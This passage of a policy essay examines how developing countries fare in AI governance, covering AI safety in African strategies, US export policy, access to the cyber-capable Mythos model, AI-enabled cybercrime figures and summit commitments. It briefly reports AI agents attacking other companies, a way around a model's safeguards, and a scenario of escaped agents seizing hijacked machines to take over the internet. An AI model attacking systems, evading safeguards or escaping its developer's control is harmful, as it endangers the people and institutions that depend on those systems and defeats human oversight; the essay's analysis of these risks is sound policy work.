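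The ratings also depend on judgement, and the paper doesn't report testing whether a second reader would give the same ones. A country's strategy also doesn't reliably predict its diplomacy. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, yet Nigeria was one of the two countries that argued at the UN for fewer limits on AI. The sample probably makes African governments look more attentive than they are, because most have no AI strategy.

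### Low risk, or little capacity to assess it?

One explanation is that safety is a luxury good, which governments pursue only after meeting more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that countries are already becoming dependent on foreign technology. They also cite research finding that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

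If low exposure alone explained low attention to safety, countries with more people online should pay more attention to it. Seven countries appear in both Iluobe and Selvan's ratings and Cai and Guan's country data.

| Country | People online | Rank for government AI readiness, out of 195 | Attention to safety in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 78% | 65 | Medium |
| Egypt | 75% | 52 | Low |
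| Ghana | 72% | 78 | Medium-high |
| Senegal | 60% | 96 | Low |
| Nigeria | 41% | 70 | High |
| Kenya | 35% | 68 | Medium-high |
| Rwanda | 32% | 74 | Medium-high |

The three least connected countries all give more attention to safety than Egypt or Senegal, which goes against the low-exposure explanation. General capacity does not explain the pattern either, because Egypt has the best readiness rank but a low safety rating. More specific capacities might matter. Rwanda has the highest score in Sub-Saharan Africa for the governance part of the index, and Kenya ranks 18th in the world for resilience. Seven countries are too few to settle the question, and internet use is a crude measure of exposure to AI.

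Many governments probably say little about structural risks because they have little influence over them. A national strategy mostly lists what a government intends to do. Ghana can train programmers and pass a privacy law, but it has no obvious way to stop a laboratory in California from losing control of a model. Iluobe and Selvan similarly note that near-term risks have identifiable victims and fit existing regulation, while governments struggle to turn concern about structural risks into policy. A government's silence on structural risks is therefore poor evidence that it considers them small.

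### Whether local harms could undo the gains

Adoption also brings losses. Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI puts about 13% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa at significant risk of replacement, while almost 10% are likely to benefit. They warn that fraud could undermine confidence in digital payments and that cyberattacks could disrupt public administration, particularly where governments digitise services faster than they secure them. But their formula leaves out such losses, so the 4% is not a net figure.

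The same estimates give a rough idea of how much harm would justify waiting. The high-adoption scenario adds 3.6 percentage points more to GDP over ten years than current conditions do. If that extra gain builds up evenly, at 0.36 points a year, a government that delayed its whole AI programme by one year to set up oversight would have a GDP 0.36% lower in each of the ten years. The delay would be worthwhile only if the oversight prevented more than that much harm each year.

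That is a high bar for justifying a general delay, but few safeguards require a general delay. A rule on credit scoring, for example, need not delay tools that give crop advice. Some safeguards also speed up adoption, because people are more willing to use a payment system or diagnostic tool they trust.

Some harms occur whether or not a country adopts AI. Iluobe and Selvan cite altered audio clips and automated accounts that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. This happened before ChatGPT launched, so slower adoption of today's AI tools would not have prevented it. A government that puts development first still needs people who can respond to such attacks.

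Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". That is fair for a clinic chatbot, which needs testing before it can help anyone, but less so for staff time in a small ministry, where sending people to a conference on superintelligence leaves fewer to test the chatbot.

### Do safety rules keep countries out?

The fear of exclusion by regulation rests on a clear mechanism, but there are few examples of such exclusion in AI so far. Many proposed frontier rules would not apply to firms that only use AI or build small models. Stauffacher's threshold, for example, would cover almost no developer outside the leading countries. Proposals to bar imports from uncertified jurisdictions are a more serious threat, because an exporter could lose its market if its government failed to set up a regulator.

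Cai and Guan argue that the European Union's AI Act could have a similar effect without a ban, because countries that want access to the EU's market or development funding may copy the law too early.

Food safety offers an older case. *Saving Two in a Billion* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001) estimated that a strict European limit on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64% compared with the international standard. But *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012) examined actual trade in groundnuts and found no significant effect from the limit. Xiong and Beghin thought domestic supply problems mattered more.

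The IMF study supports the same conclusion for AI. It identifies electricity, connectivity, skills and finance as the main barriers to adoption, and the problem it reports with regulation is that there is too little of it. The restrictions that most directly keep countries from frontier AI today, such as American chip licences and developers' decisions to withhold models, came about without any global safety agreement.

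Exclusion by regulation is therefore mostly a future risk, but governments could easily reduce it now. They could exempt small developers from frontier rules and, as Cai and Guan recommend, recognise one another's testing tools. A Ghanaian start-up would then pay for one audit instead of several.

### The American version

The US government's case for adoption starts from the goal of American leadership in AI. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and, three days later, signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. In September 2025, a year before his warning about global governance, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international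 control of AI.

The programme for spreading American AI comes from an executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications in fields such as health, education and farming. Selected packages can receive diplomatic support and federal loans or guarantees. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

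Trump went further in September 2026 and dismissed the risks themselves. In a post about fears that AI would take over the world, he called himself "the Hoax Buster", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also claimed that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

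At the UN General Assembly on September 22, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, after a new report by UN scientists warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump spoke less than an hour later and compared such warnings to those about climate change (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", but also said that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

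The claim that the risks are a hoax is the weakest part of the American position. Several leading American developers had just asked for regulation, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies that summer. Trump's own order on early government access to frontier models also makes little sense if none of the risks are real.

The objection to central control doesn't depend on that claim. A global regulator could be slow, a hostile government could gain influence over it, and a mistake in its rules would affect everyone at once. Countries with different rules, by contrast, can learn from one another. These are good arguments against a world AI agency, but they have less force against the framework the UN's envoy described in Bridgetown, which would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

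Exports and private deals can deliver computing power faster than a UN fund that does not yet have the money. Schindler and colleagues list a $1 billion data centre campus in Kenya announced by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, and a $700 million partnership between Nvidia and Cassava Technologies to install 12,000 graphics processors in five African countries. But Sub-Saharan Africa's data centres are concentrated in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya, so the countries furthest behind may wait longest. Even in the kinds of African infrastructure that attract the most private money, about half of projects have needed public support.

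Buyers and sellers also want different things from these deals. The Chinese firm Tencent has announced a $2 billion investment in cloud computing in Africa. Schindler and colleagues expect African governments to get more choice and better prices from having both Chinese and Western suppliers. The American programme is meant to win customers away from China, and if it succeeded completely, African governments would lose that advantage. Cai and Guan warn more generally that foreign suppliers can build their own data standards and purchasing terms into a country's systems.

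A government that puts development first could still buy an American AI package and use it well, but the purchase would not give it a reason to oppose rules at the UN. The Democratic Republic of Congo wants both AI infrastructure and a part in writing the standards, and the American export programme offers only the infrastructure.

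## Are excluded countries more exposed, and would capacity protect them?

A country that adopts AI quickly also moves more of its payments, records and public services online, where attackers can reach them. Cyber risk is therefore a good test of the claim that excluded countries share the dangers of AI but lack the means to meet them, and it offers more evidence than any other danger does. The claim combines three separate things:

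- exposure: how often attackers try to harm a country, and how much they could take or disrupt
- resilience: how well the country can stop attacks, limit the damage and recover
- influence: how far it can affect decisions that others make, such as who may use a dangerous model and who gets a warning

Losses depend on both exposure and resilience. If criminals make 1,000 attempts on one country, 2% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the country loses $1 million. A less connected country that faces 200 attempts loses the same amount if 10% succeed. With the first country's defences, it would lose only $200,000. If it became as connected as the first country and faced 1,000 attempts without better defences, it would lose $5 million. Influence can help earlier, by keeping dangerous tools out of circulation for longer or giving defenders time to prepare.

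### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model could find "zero-day" flaws, which a program's maker does not yet know about, and write working attacks that used them. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The scan that found it cost less than $50, but it was part of a series of runs that cost $20,000. The paper also reports that Mythos found 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, compared with 22 that an earlier Anthropic model found in a similar study. Defenders normally have some time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it, but a model like Mythos could shorten that time to almost nothing.

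Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, all American. They included technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip designer Nvidia, security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

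Governments and central banks got very different amounts of information. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the largest American banks to discuss the model. Britain's AI Security Institute got access and published its own tests in April. India's finance minister had to assess the risk without access, at a meeting with bank chiefs and cybersecurity agencies on April 23. In May, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, Anthropic was due to brief finance ministries and central banks in the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and the board's chair, had asked for the briefing. Most developing countries are not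 in the G20, and a central bank that only gets a briefing still cannot use the model to scan its own code.

The European Union also had to wait for access to Mythos. In May it still had none, although OpenAI had given the European Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic then decided to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

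| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Project Glasswing starts with about 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends it to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 12 | A US order bars foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| June 26 | Washington lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
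| September 10 | The European Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

The June 12 order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which the company considered narrow and minor. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the public version came back after about two and a half weeks. But on July 1 Anthropic was still asking Washington to let the international Glasswing partners use Mythos 5, according to the Free Press Journal. By the time Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported ENISA's access, there was already a version 5.1, which the agency did not have, according to Techzine's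 *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The current version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists who apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a code review that used 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $1,120. A bank in Accra could probably afford that, but it would also need to pass the vetting and have people to fix the problems the model found.

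In the first months, wealth did not guarantee access. The EU lacked it, and Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out access, although a British government institute already had it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that American banks "of all sizes" were concerned about access. Organisations had a better chance of access if they were American, were large or maintained widely used software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned in June that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

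The insiders' lead was also short. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out within weeks and passed 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. According to IDSA, two independent laboratories got similar but less accurate findings with cheaper public models. Both defenders and attackers without Mythos therefore still had useful tools in the spring of 2026.

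### Are excluded countries attacked more?

The most widely quoted figures on AI and crime in Africa come from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. The response rate was 94% in West Africa and 56% in East Africa. INTERPOL states that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, and allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of reported crimes.

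The figure is almost certainly a share of countries. INTERPOL adds the 47% of answers that were "occasionally" to the 8% that were "frequently", and those percentages match 17 and 3 countries out of 36. About 20 governments therefore said that criminals used AI at least occasionally. Their answers would fit AI playing a part in 5% of crimes or in 50%. The answers also involve some guesswork, since investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent email. Only 22% of digital forensic units in the survey had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

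INTERPOL also reports that losses rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and victims from 35,000 to 87,000. It credits the figures to Microsoft, but they closely match the results of two police operations. The first, Operation Serengeti, ran in September and October 2024 and identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide, according to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024). The second, Operation Serengeti 2.0, ran from June to August 2025 and identified 87,858 victims and nearly $485 million in losses, according to CyberScoop. The apparent rise in crime is therefore probably the difference between what police found in two months of 2024 and in three months of 2025.

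One cryptocurrency scheme in Zambia accounts for the whole increase. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) attributes 65,000 victims and an estimated $300 million in losses to it. Without that scheme, the 2025 operation would have found about 23,000 victims and $185 million in losses, both lower than the year before. Crime may well still have grown a great deal. INTERPOL puts the direct damage across Africa in 2025 at $5 billion or more, ten times the figure repeated in headlines, but that estimate also depends on incomplete national data.

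Countries with better police and stricter reporting rules record more crime, so improved capacity can look like increased exposure in self-reported figures. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of respondents said underreporting was a pervasive problem. Companies' automatic detections avoid some of this problem, but they depend on where the companies have customers. South Africa accounted for 92% of the security firm TrendAI's African detections of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. South Africa has many more networks and businesses worth attacking than most of its neighbours, and probably more customers of security firms.

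None of this shows that excluded countries face more attacks than rich ones. Attackers seem to target well-connected, wealthy places, which would give the least connected countries some protection for now. Some attacks also go from African countries to rich ones. Of the cases TrendAI detected in Africa in which criminals impersonated a company's managers or suppliers by email, 70% originated in South Africa and 29% in Nigeria. INTERPOL says the South African groups mainly target firms in the United States. Better policing in South Africa would therefore protect American companies, as one would expect of a weakest-link risk.

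AI could remove the protection that comes from being unprofitable to attack. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on a company's network uses about 100 million tokens. This would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest. Suppose a criminal has a one-in-ten chance of extorting $20,000 from a rural credit union. The expected takings are $2,000, so a $5,000 attempt would lose money but a $100 attempt would be very profitable. However, these prices are per attempt, and a cheap model might fail almost every time. In the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, only Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps, and only in some attempts.

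### Are they less able to cope?

The evidence on resilience is stronger. The World Bank found weak cybersecurity capacity in 77% of the emerging and developing economies that face the highest financial-sector risks, but only 12% of high-income countries, according to *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of income because it sets the riskiest developing countries against all rich ones. Suppose 30 of 100 developing economies were in the highest-risk group. If 23 of those 30 (77%) and 21 of the other 70 (30%) had weak capacity, the share for all 100 would be 44%. That would still be far above the 12% for rich countries, but the gap would be about half as large. The figures also measure preparation rather than harm, and a country with a poor cybersecurity strategy can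 escape serious damage for years.

Median bank capital in developing countries was 18.2% of risk-weighted assets in 2024, so most banks there could absorb a substantial theft, but capital does not restart a payment system. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for organisations that provide financial services to poor people, describes a ransomware attack in July 2024 on one technology supplier to small banks in rural India. Customers of nearly 300 institutions could not make digital payments or withdraw cash. Nobody reported a financial loss, so a count of financial losses would miss the harm to villagers left without money for food or medicine.

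INTERPOL's survey also shows how little help is available after an attack. In 94% of replies, agencies said they lacked enough tools for digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers and phones). Only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than ten. Police agencies have an interest in reporting shortages to an organisation whose donors fund training and equipment, so they may somewhat overstate them. But the small size of the units is harder to dismiss because it is easy to check.

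Money helps a country keep its computer systems up to date, but rich countries sometimes fail to do so as well. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spreads by itself, disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computers around the world. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. Many of the computers the worm hit in both India and Britain had outdated software or lacked the patch.

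### Patches that protect everyone

The best argument that exclusion from Glasswing is not a disaster is that its members mostly repair software that everyone uses. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, a user in Lusaka gets the same repair as a user in London, often automatically. This makes finding flaws close to a best-shot public good, one that a single capable contributor can provide for everyone. Installing the repairs is different, because every organisation has to update its own machines.

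In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, published emergency fixes for two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

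The PHP example supports the case for free repairs. A website owner in an excluded country could install the fix on the same day as the BBC, without belonging to a club or having a say in one. But the BBC also had staff who could decide within hours to restrict a site. A small ministry may depend on a contractor who built its website years ago and can no longer be reached. Five days without mass attacks is also a short test, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the published repair and keep using it against anyone who has not installed the fix.

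A large increase in repairs can even leave slow organisations worse off. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the number of critical flaws published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after April 1, 2026. Suppose one in a hundred affects a particular hospital, whose only technician can test and install four repairs a month. The hospital used to need about three a month, so it kept up. Now it needs about six and falls behind by two a month, and after a year 24 known flaws are open to anyone who reads the public list. Automatic updates would solve much of this, though not for old equipment whose maker no longer supports it.

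Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also reflects growth in the software industry and security research. The bottleneck is less doubtful. Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws were now the slowest steps, even among its well-resourced partners.

### Readiness or treaties?

In an allAfrica analysis first published in African Arguments, Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has plenty of legal frameworks but lacks readiness. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity, for example, came into force in 2023. But a single fraud may involve a bank, a phone company and a cryptocurrency exchange in different countries, and a convention does not make them share evidence before the money disappears. Skweyiya-Gushu recommends regular exercises in which police, banks and phone companies respond together to a simulated attack.

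Operation Serengeti 2.0 is Skweyiya-Gushu's main example of readiness. Investigators from 18 African countries and Britain arrested 1,209 people and recovered $97.4 million, about a fifth of the losses they linked to the crimes. They had trained together, and security companies had given them intelligence on suspicious addresses and domains. The British government funded the wider programme. The result is good evidence that practical help can work, although arrests and recovered money do not measure how much crime the operation prevented.

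INTERPOL's survey suggests that law matters more than Skweyiya-Gushu allows. Although 83% of respondents had dedicated cybercrime laws, enough to call the legal gap small, half reported significant difficulties in cross-border cases, such as conflicting definitions of crimes and different rules on how long companies must keep data. Even trained investigators cannot use evidence that another country's phone company is not allowed to give them. Another general treaty would probably add little, but agreement on a few procedures could help a good deal.

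Mobile phone fraud shows the value and limits of a country acting alone. Nigeria linked SIM cards to its national identity database, and INTERPOL credits this with a significant fall in fraud in 2024. The following year, the main centres of fraud moved to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where checks were weaker. Tanzania also reported 19% fewer fraud attempts after it enforced registration more strictly, which is hard to reconcile with fraud having moved there. Still, the Nigerian case suggests that capacity in one country can push criminals towards its neighbours, so regional help would protect more people than the same help given to one country.

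### Would access or a voice have changed the outcome?

The main cases give mixed answers, because many attacks exploit ordinary weaknesses that nobody needs a frontier model to find.

| Case | Weak point | Would a model like Mythos have helped defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Namibia's telecoms breach, 2024 | An administrative portal open to the public internet | Little; a basic check would have found it |
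| WannaCry in India, 2017 | Computers that lacked an available patch | No |
| SIM fraud in Kenya, 2025 | Weak identity checks at phone companies | No |
| Indian banks' customised software | Old code with undiscovered flaws | Yes, if the banks could repair what it found |

The Namibian breach exposed nearly 500,000 records. In Kenya, criminals used more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards to take an estimated $3.8 million. Governments could have prevented much of this with competent administrators and stricter checks, which are far cheaper than a national AI industry. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence.

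The case for access is strongest for software that only one country uses, because Glasswing's foreign members have little reason to check it. IDSA explains that Indian banks have added layers of specialised programs around old central systems. India's national payments corporation sought early access to Mythos, but Washington had stopped Anthropic from adding more organisations at the time. IDSA concludes that access alone would not solve India's problems, because the model might find too many serious flaws for understaffed institutions to handle. It also notes that sending critical payment code to a foreign model conflicts with India's wish to keep such data at home.

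Aldasoro and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopt AI are most resilient to cyber risk when they also develop it themselves, which is a further reason to build local skill. Developing AI need not mean training a frontier model. An Indian bank, for example, could adapt an open-weight model to check its own code.

A country's influence matters more when a foreign government controls the tool. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American laboratory for access, and that Washington could then block everyone waiting for it overnight with "no European say at all". In May, a Commission spokesperson had said that the EU would gain new enforcement powers over AI in August and would then ensure access "if needed". ENISA got access in September, but Anthropic had already agreed to it in June, so the new powers may not have been the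 reason. Barbados could not make a comparable threat, because few developers would change their plans to keep its market.

It is harder to identify harm that earlier European access would have prevented. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argued that firms outside the United States needed access to Glasswing or something like it, because unrepaired weaknesses in one part of the financial network could spread to the rest. But it reported no evidence of an immediate systemic threat.

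Giving every country a vote on who could use Mythos might have made things worse, because each additional user would have created another way for the model to leak. IDSA reports that a small group got unauthorised access through an outside contractor on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The countries with the weakest defences would have had the most to lose from a leak. They had a better claim to advance warning, help installing repairs and a way to submit critical local software for checking. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* proposes a shared early-warning system among developing countries, but such a system would still need someone inside Glasswing to warn its members.

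### Who hears first

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, is the most recent test of early warning. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

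Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Governments that received no briefing had to rely on the public statements.

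Those statements contain the most important advice, because the newer standards are public and any government can start using them. But an uninformed government has no way to set priorities. Suppose Ghana has 400 government systems to convert and can manage 20 a month, which would take 20 months. If it knew that only 100 used a weak algorithm, it could convert those first and finish the urgent part in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do know which algorithms are weak, plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

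Telling everyone would also be dangerous, because a secret shared with 193 governments would probably leak, and attackers could then concentrate on whoever was slowest to replace the old cryptography. Excluded countries would probably be among the slowest, so they benefit from the secrecy too. A reasonable compromise would be to give national cybersecurity agencies a ranked list of systems to replace, without explaining the weaknesses. That would still give attackers a hint, so the list might have to include some secure systems as well. Somebody has to decide when helping the people who depend on the old cryptography matters more than protecting the secret. So far, two companies and the US government have made that decision.

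### Biological misuse and loss of control

A country with few computers offers hackers few targets, but it is still exposed to a biological attack because a contagious disease can reach people who have never used the internet. Protection against disease is also harder to distribute. Firefox's developers can send a patch to every user at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine needs factories, refrigeration and nurses. Once a disease is spreading, local laboratories and clinics would matter a great deal, and early detection in one country would give others time to act.

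Those clinics could do little to stop someone from making the pathogen. If AI supplied the missing expertise, prevention would depend largely on the developer's safeguards and on the companies that sell biological materials. Anthropic separately vets life scientists before they can use Mythos 5.2 for advanced biology. A health ministry in an excluded country has to trust that vetting, and cannot improve it by expanding its own health workforce.

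Local defence would probably matter least if a developer lost control of a very capable AI, though it might still help somewhat. Amodei fears that escaped agents could take over the internet using a network of hijacked machines, and many such machines already exist. The security firm Fortinet detected hijacked-computer networks 40.5 million times in Cameroon in 2025, though one infected machine can set off many detections. Cleaning up those computers would leave an escaped agent fewer to use. But a police unit of ten people would probably do little to stop an AI that had got past its own developer's security. Barbados could disconnect a bank or a power station if it were warned in time, but only the developer, or a government with authority over the developer, could have prevented the escape.

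## What happened to safety when forums took up both subjects

International forums give a country that could not stop an AI from escaping a foreign laboratory a chance to press for precautions from those who could. But supporters of a separate safety track fear dilution, the loss of specific safety commitments when a forum's agenda or membership grows.

Two series of meetings offer a test of this fear. The AI summits began in 2023 with a focus mainly on safety and later gave more room to development. The United Nations meetings included every country and covered both subjects from the start. A commitment counts as specific here if it makes clear who will do what, and preferably by when. For example, a promise to publish a safety plan before the next summit qualifies, unlike a promise to promote trustworthy AI.

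### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Safety commitments | Capacity commitments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Shared research on frontier risks | General support for developing countries | An international scientific report on AI safety; the first safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | Company risk limits and published safety plans; work on shared thresholds for severe risk | An aim to narrow AI divides | Safety plans from most large developers; a network of institutes; no shared thresholds |
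| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain | No new ones | Wider access to AI as a leading priority | A public-interest AI foundation with an initial $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | No concrete commitment to regulate AI | Voluntary initiatives on access and skills | Another summit, due in Geneva in 2027 |

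The Bletchley Declaration, signed at what Britain called the "AI Safety Summit", has the strongest description of the danger. Its signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. But they mainly promised to support research and keep meeting, which is much less than this wording suggests. The summit also took up the AI divide. The signatories welcomed efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity, and during the summit Britain announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

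The Seoul summit produced the most specific commitments of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to decide, with advice from others, what level of risk from a frontier model would be unacceptable, justify that limit, plan how to stay below it and keep its policies up to date. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a company that could not keep a model's risk below the limit was not to develop the model. The commitments are voluntary, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy texts, lists them as a private-sector proposal that no government has enacted.

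Ministers in Seoul also named specific dangers, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. They planned to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. These safety commitments grew even though South Korea had already widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity".

The Paris statement left out the thresholds. In it, governments listed wider access to AI first among their priorities. On safety, they praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They did not say what had become of the proposals that ministers had promised nine months before.

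The New Delhi declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). It relied on voluntary initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Safety stayed on the agenda, but without binding deadlines.

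Specific safety commitments therefore declined after Seoul, but part of the work continued elsewhere. Companies kept revising their safety plans, and American officials agreed with several developers to test models before release. These tests may matter more to a Kenyan citizen than a paragraph in a declaration. But Kenya signed the Seoul statement and has no part in an agreement between OpenAI and the US government, so excluded countries lose a say in the work even where safety doesn't suffer.

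### Was inclusion to blame?

Arithmetic gives some support to the fear of dilution. A text that every signatory must accept can be no stronger than the least willing country allows. If each country's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the lowest limit among *n* countries averages 10/(*n* + 1). That average is 0.8 for the 11 signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration, 0.3 for the 29 at Bletchley and 0.1 for the 86 in New Delhi.

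Real countries do not have random limits, though, and one that dislikes a text can decline to sign it. It matters a great deal which country is least willing. If three founders would accept texts of strength 8, 7 and 6, a newcomer with a limit of 5 lowers the result from 6 to 5. If an election lowers the first founder's limit from 8 to 2, the result falls to 2, whether or not anyone else has joined.

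The summits look more like the second case. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. All but Brazil also signed the more specific ministerial statement in Seoul. The main country missing from that statement was China, which builds frontier AI.

Several other things had changed before the Paris summit. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and put adoption ahead of safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that rivalled leading American ones, which made other governments more anxious about falling behind. Emmanuel Macron, the host, announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. A government courting AI investors has its own reasons to keep limits off the agenda, and France would have had those reasons even if no developing countries had attended.

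Britain's refusal to sign the Paris text is especially hard to blame on inclusion. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security, so Britain refused partly because the text was too weak. The United States also refused, while objecting to heavy regulation, and neither country had asked for more capacity building.

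The summits' format made it easy to drop commitments. Each host chose a new title, from "Safety" in Britain to "Action" in France and "Impact" in India, and the series had no permanent secretariat to report on old promises. The French organisers could therefore leave out the Seoul thresholds without persuading anyone to abolish them.

The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership hardly changes. Since 2023 it has run the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report how they manage the risks of advanced AI. Its ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026. In June its leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in Évian, then adopted nine declarations, including one on children's safety online. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues point out. The comparison isn't perfect, because France had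 also invited India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea to join discussions. Still, seven rich governments wrote the texts, and they too left out a frontier safety process. The American and British safety institutes also changed course without pressure from excluded countries.

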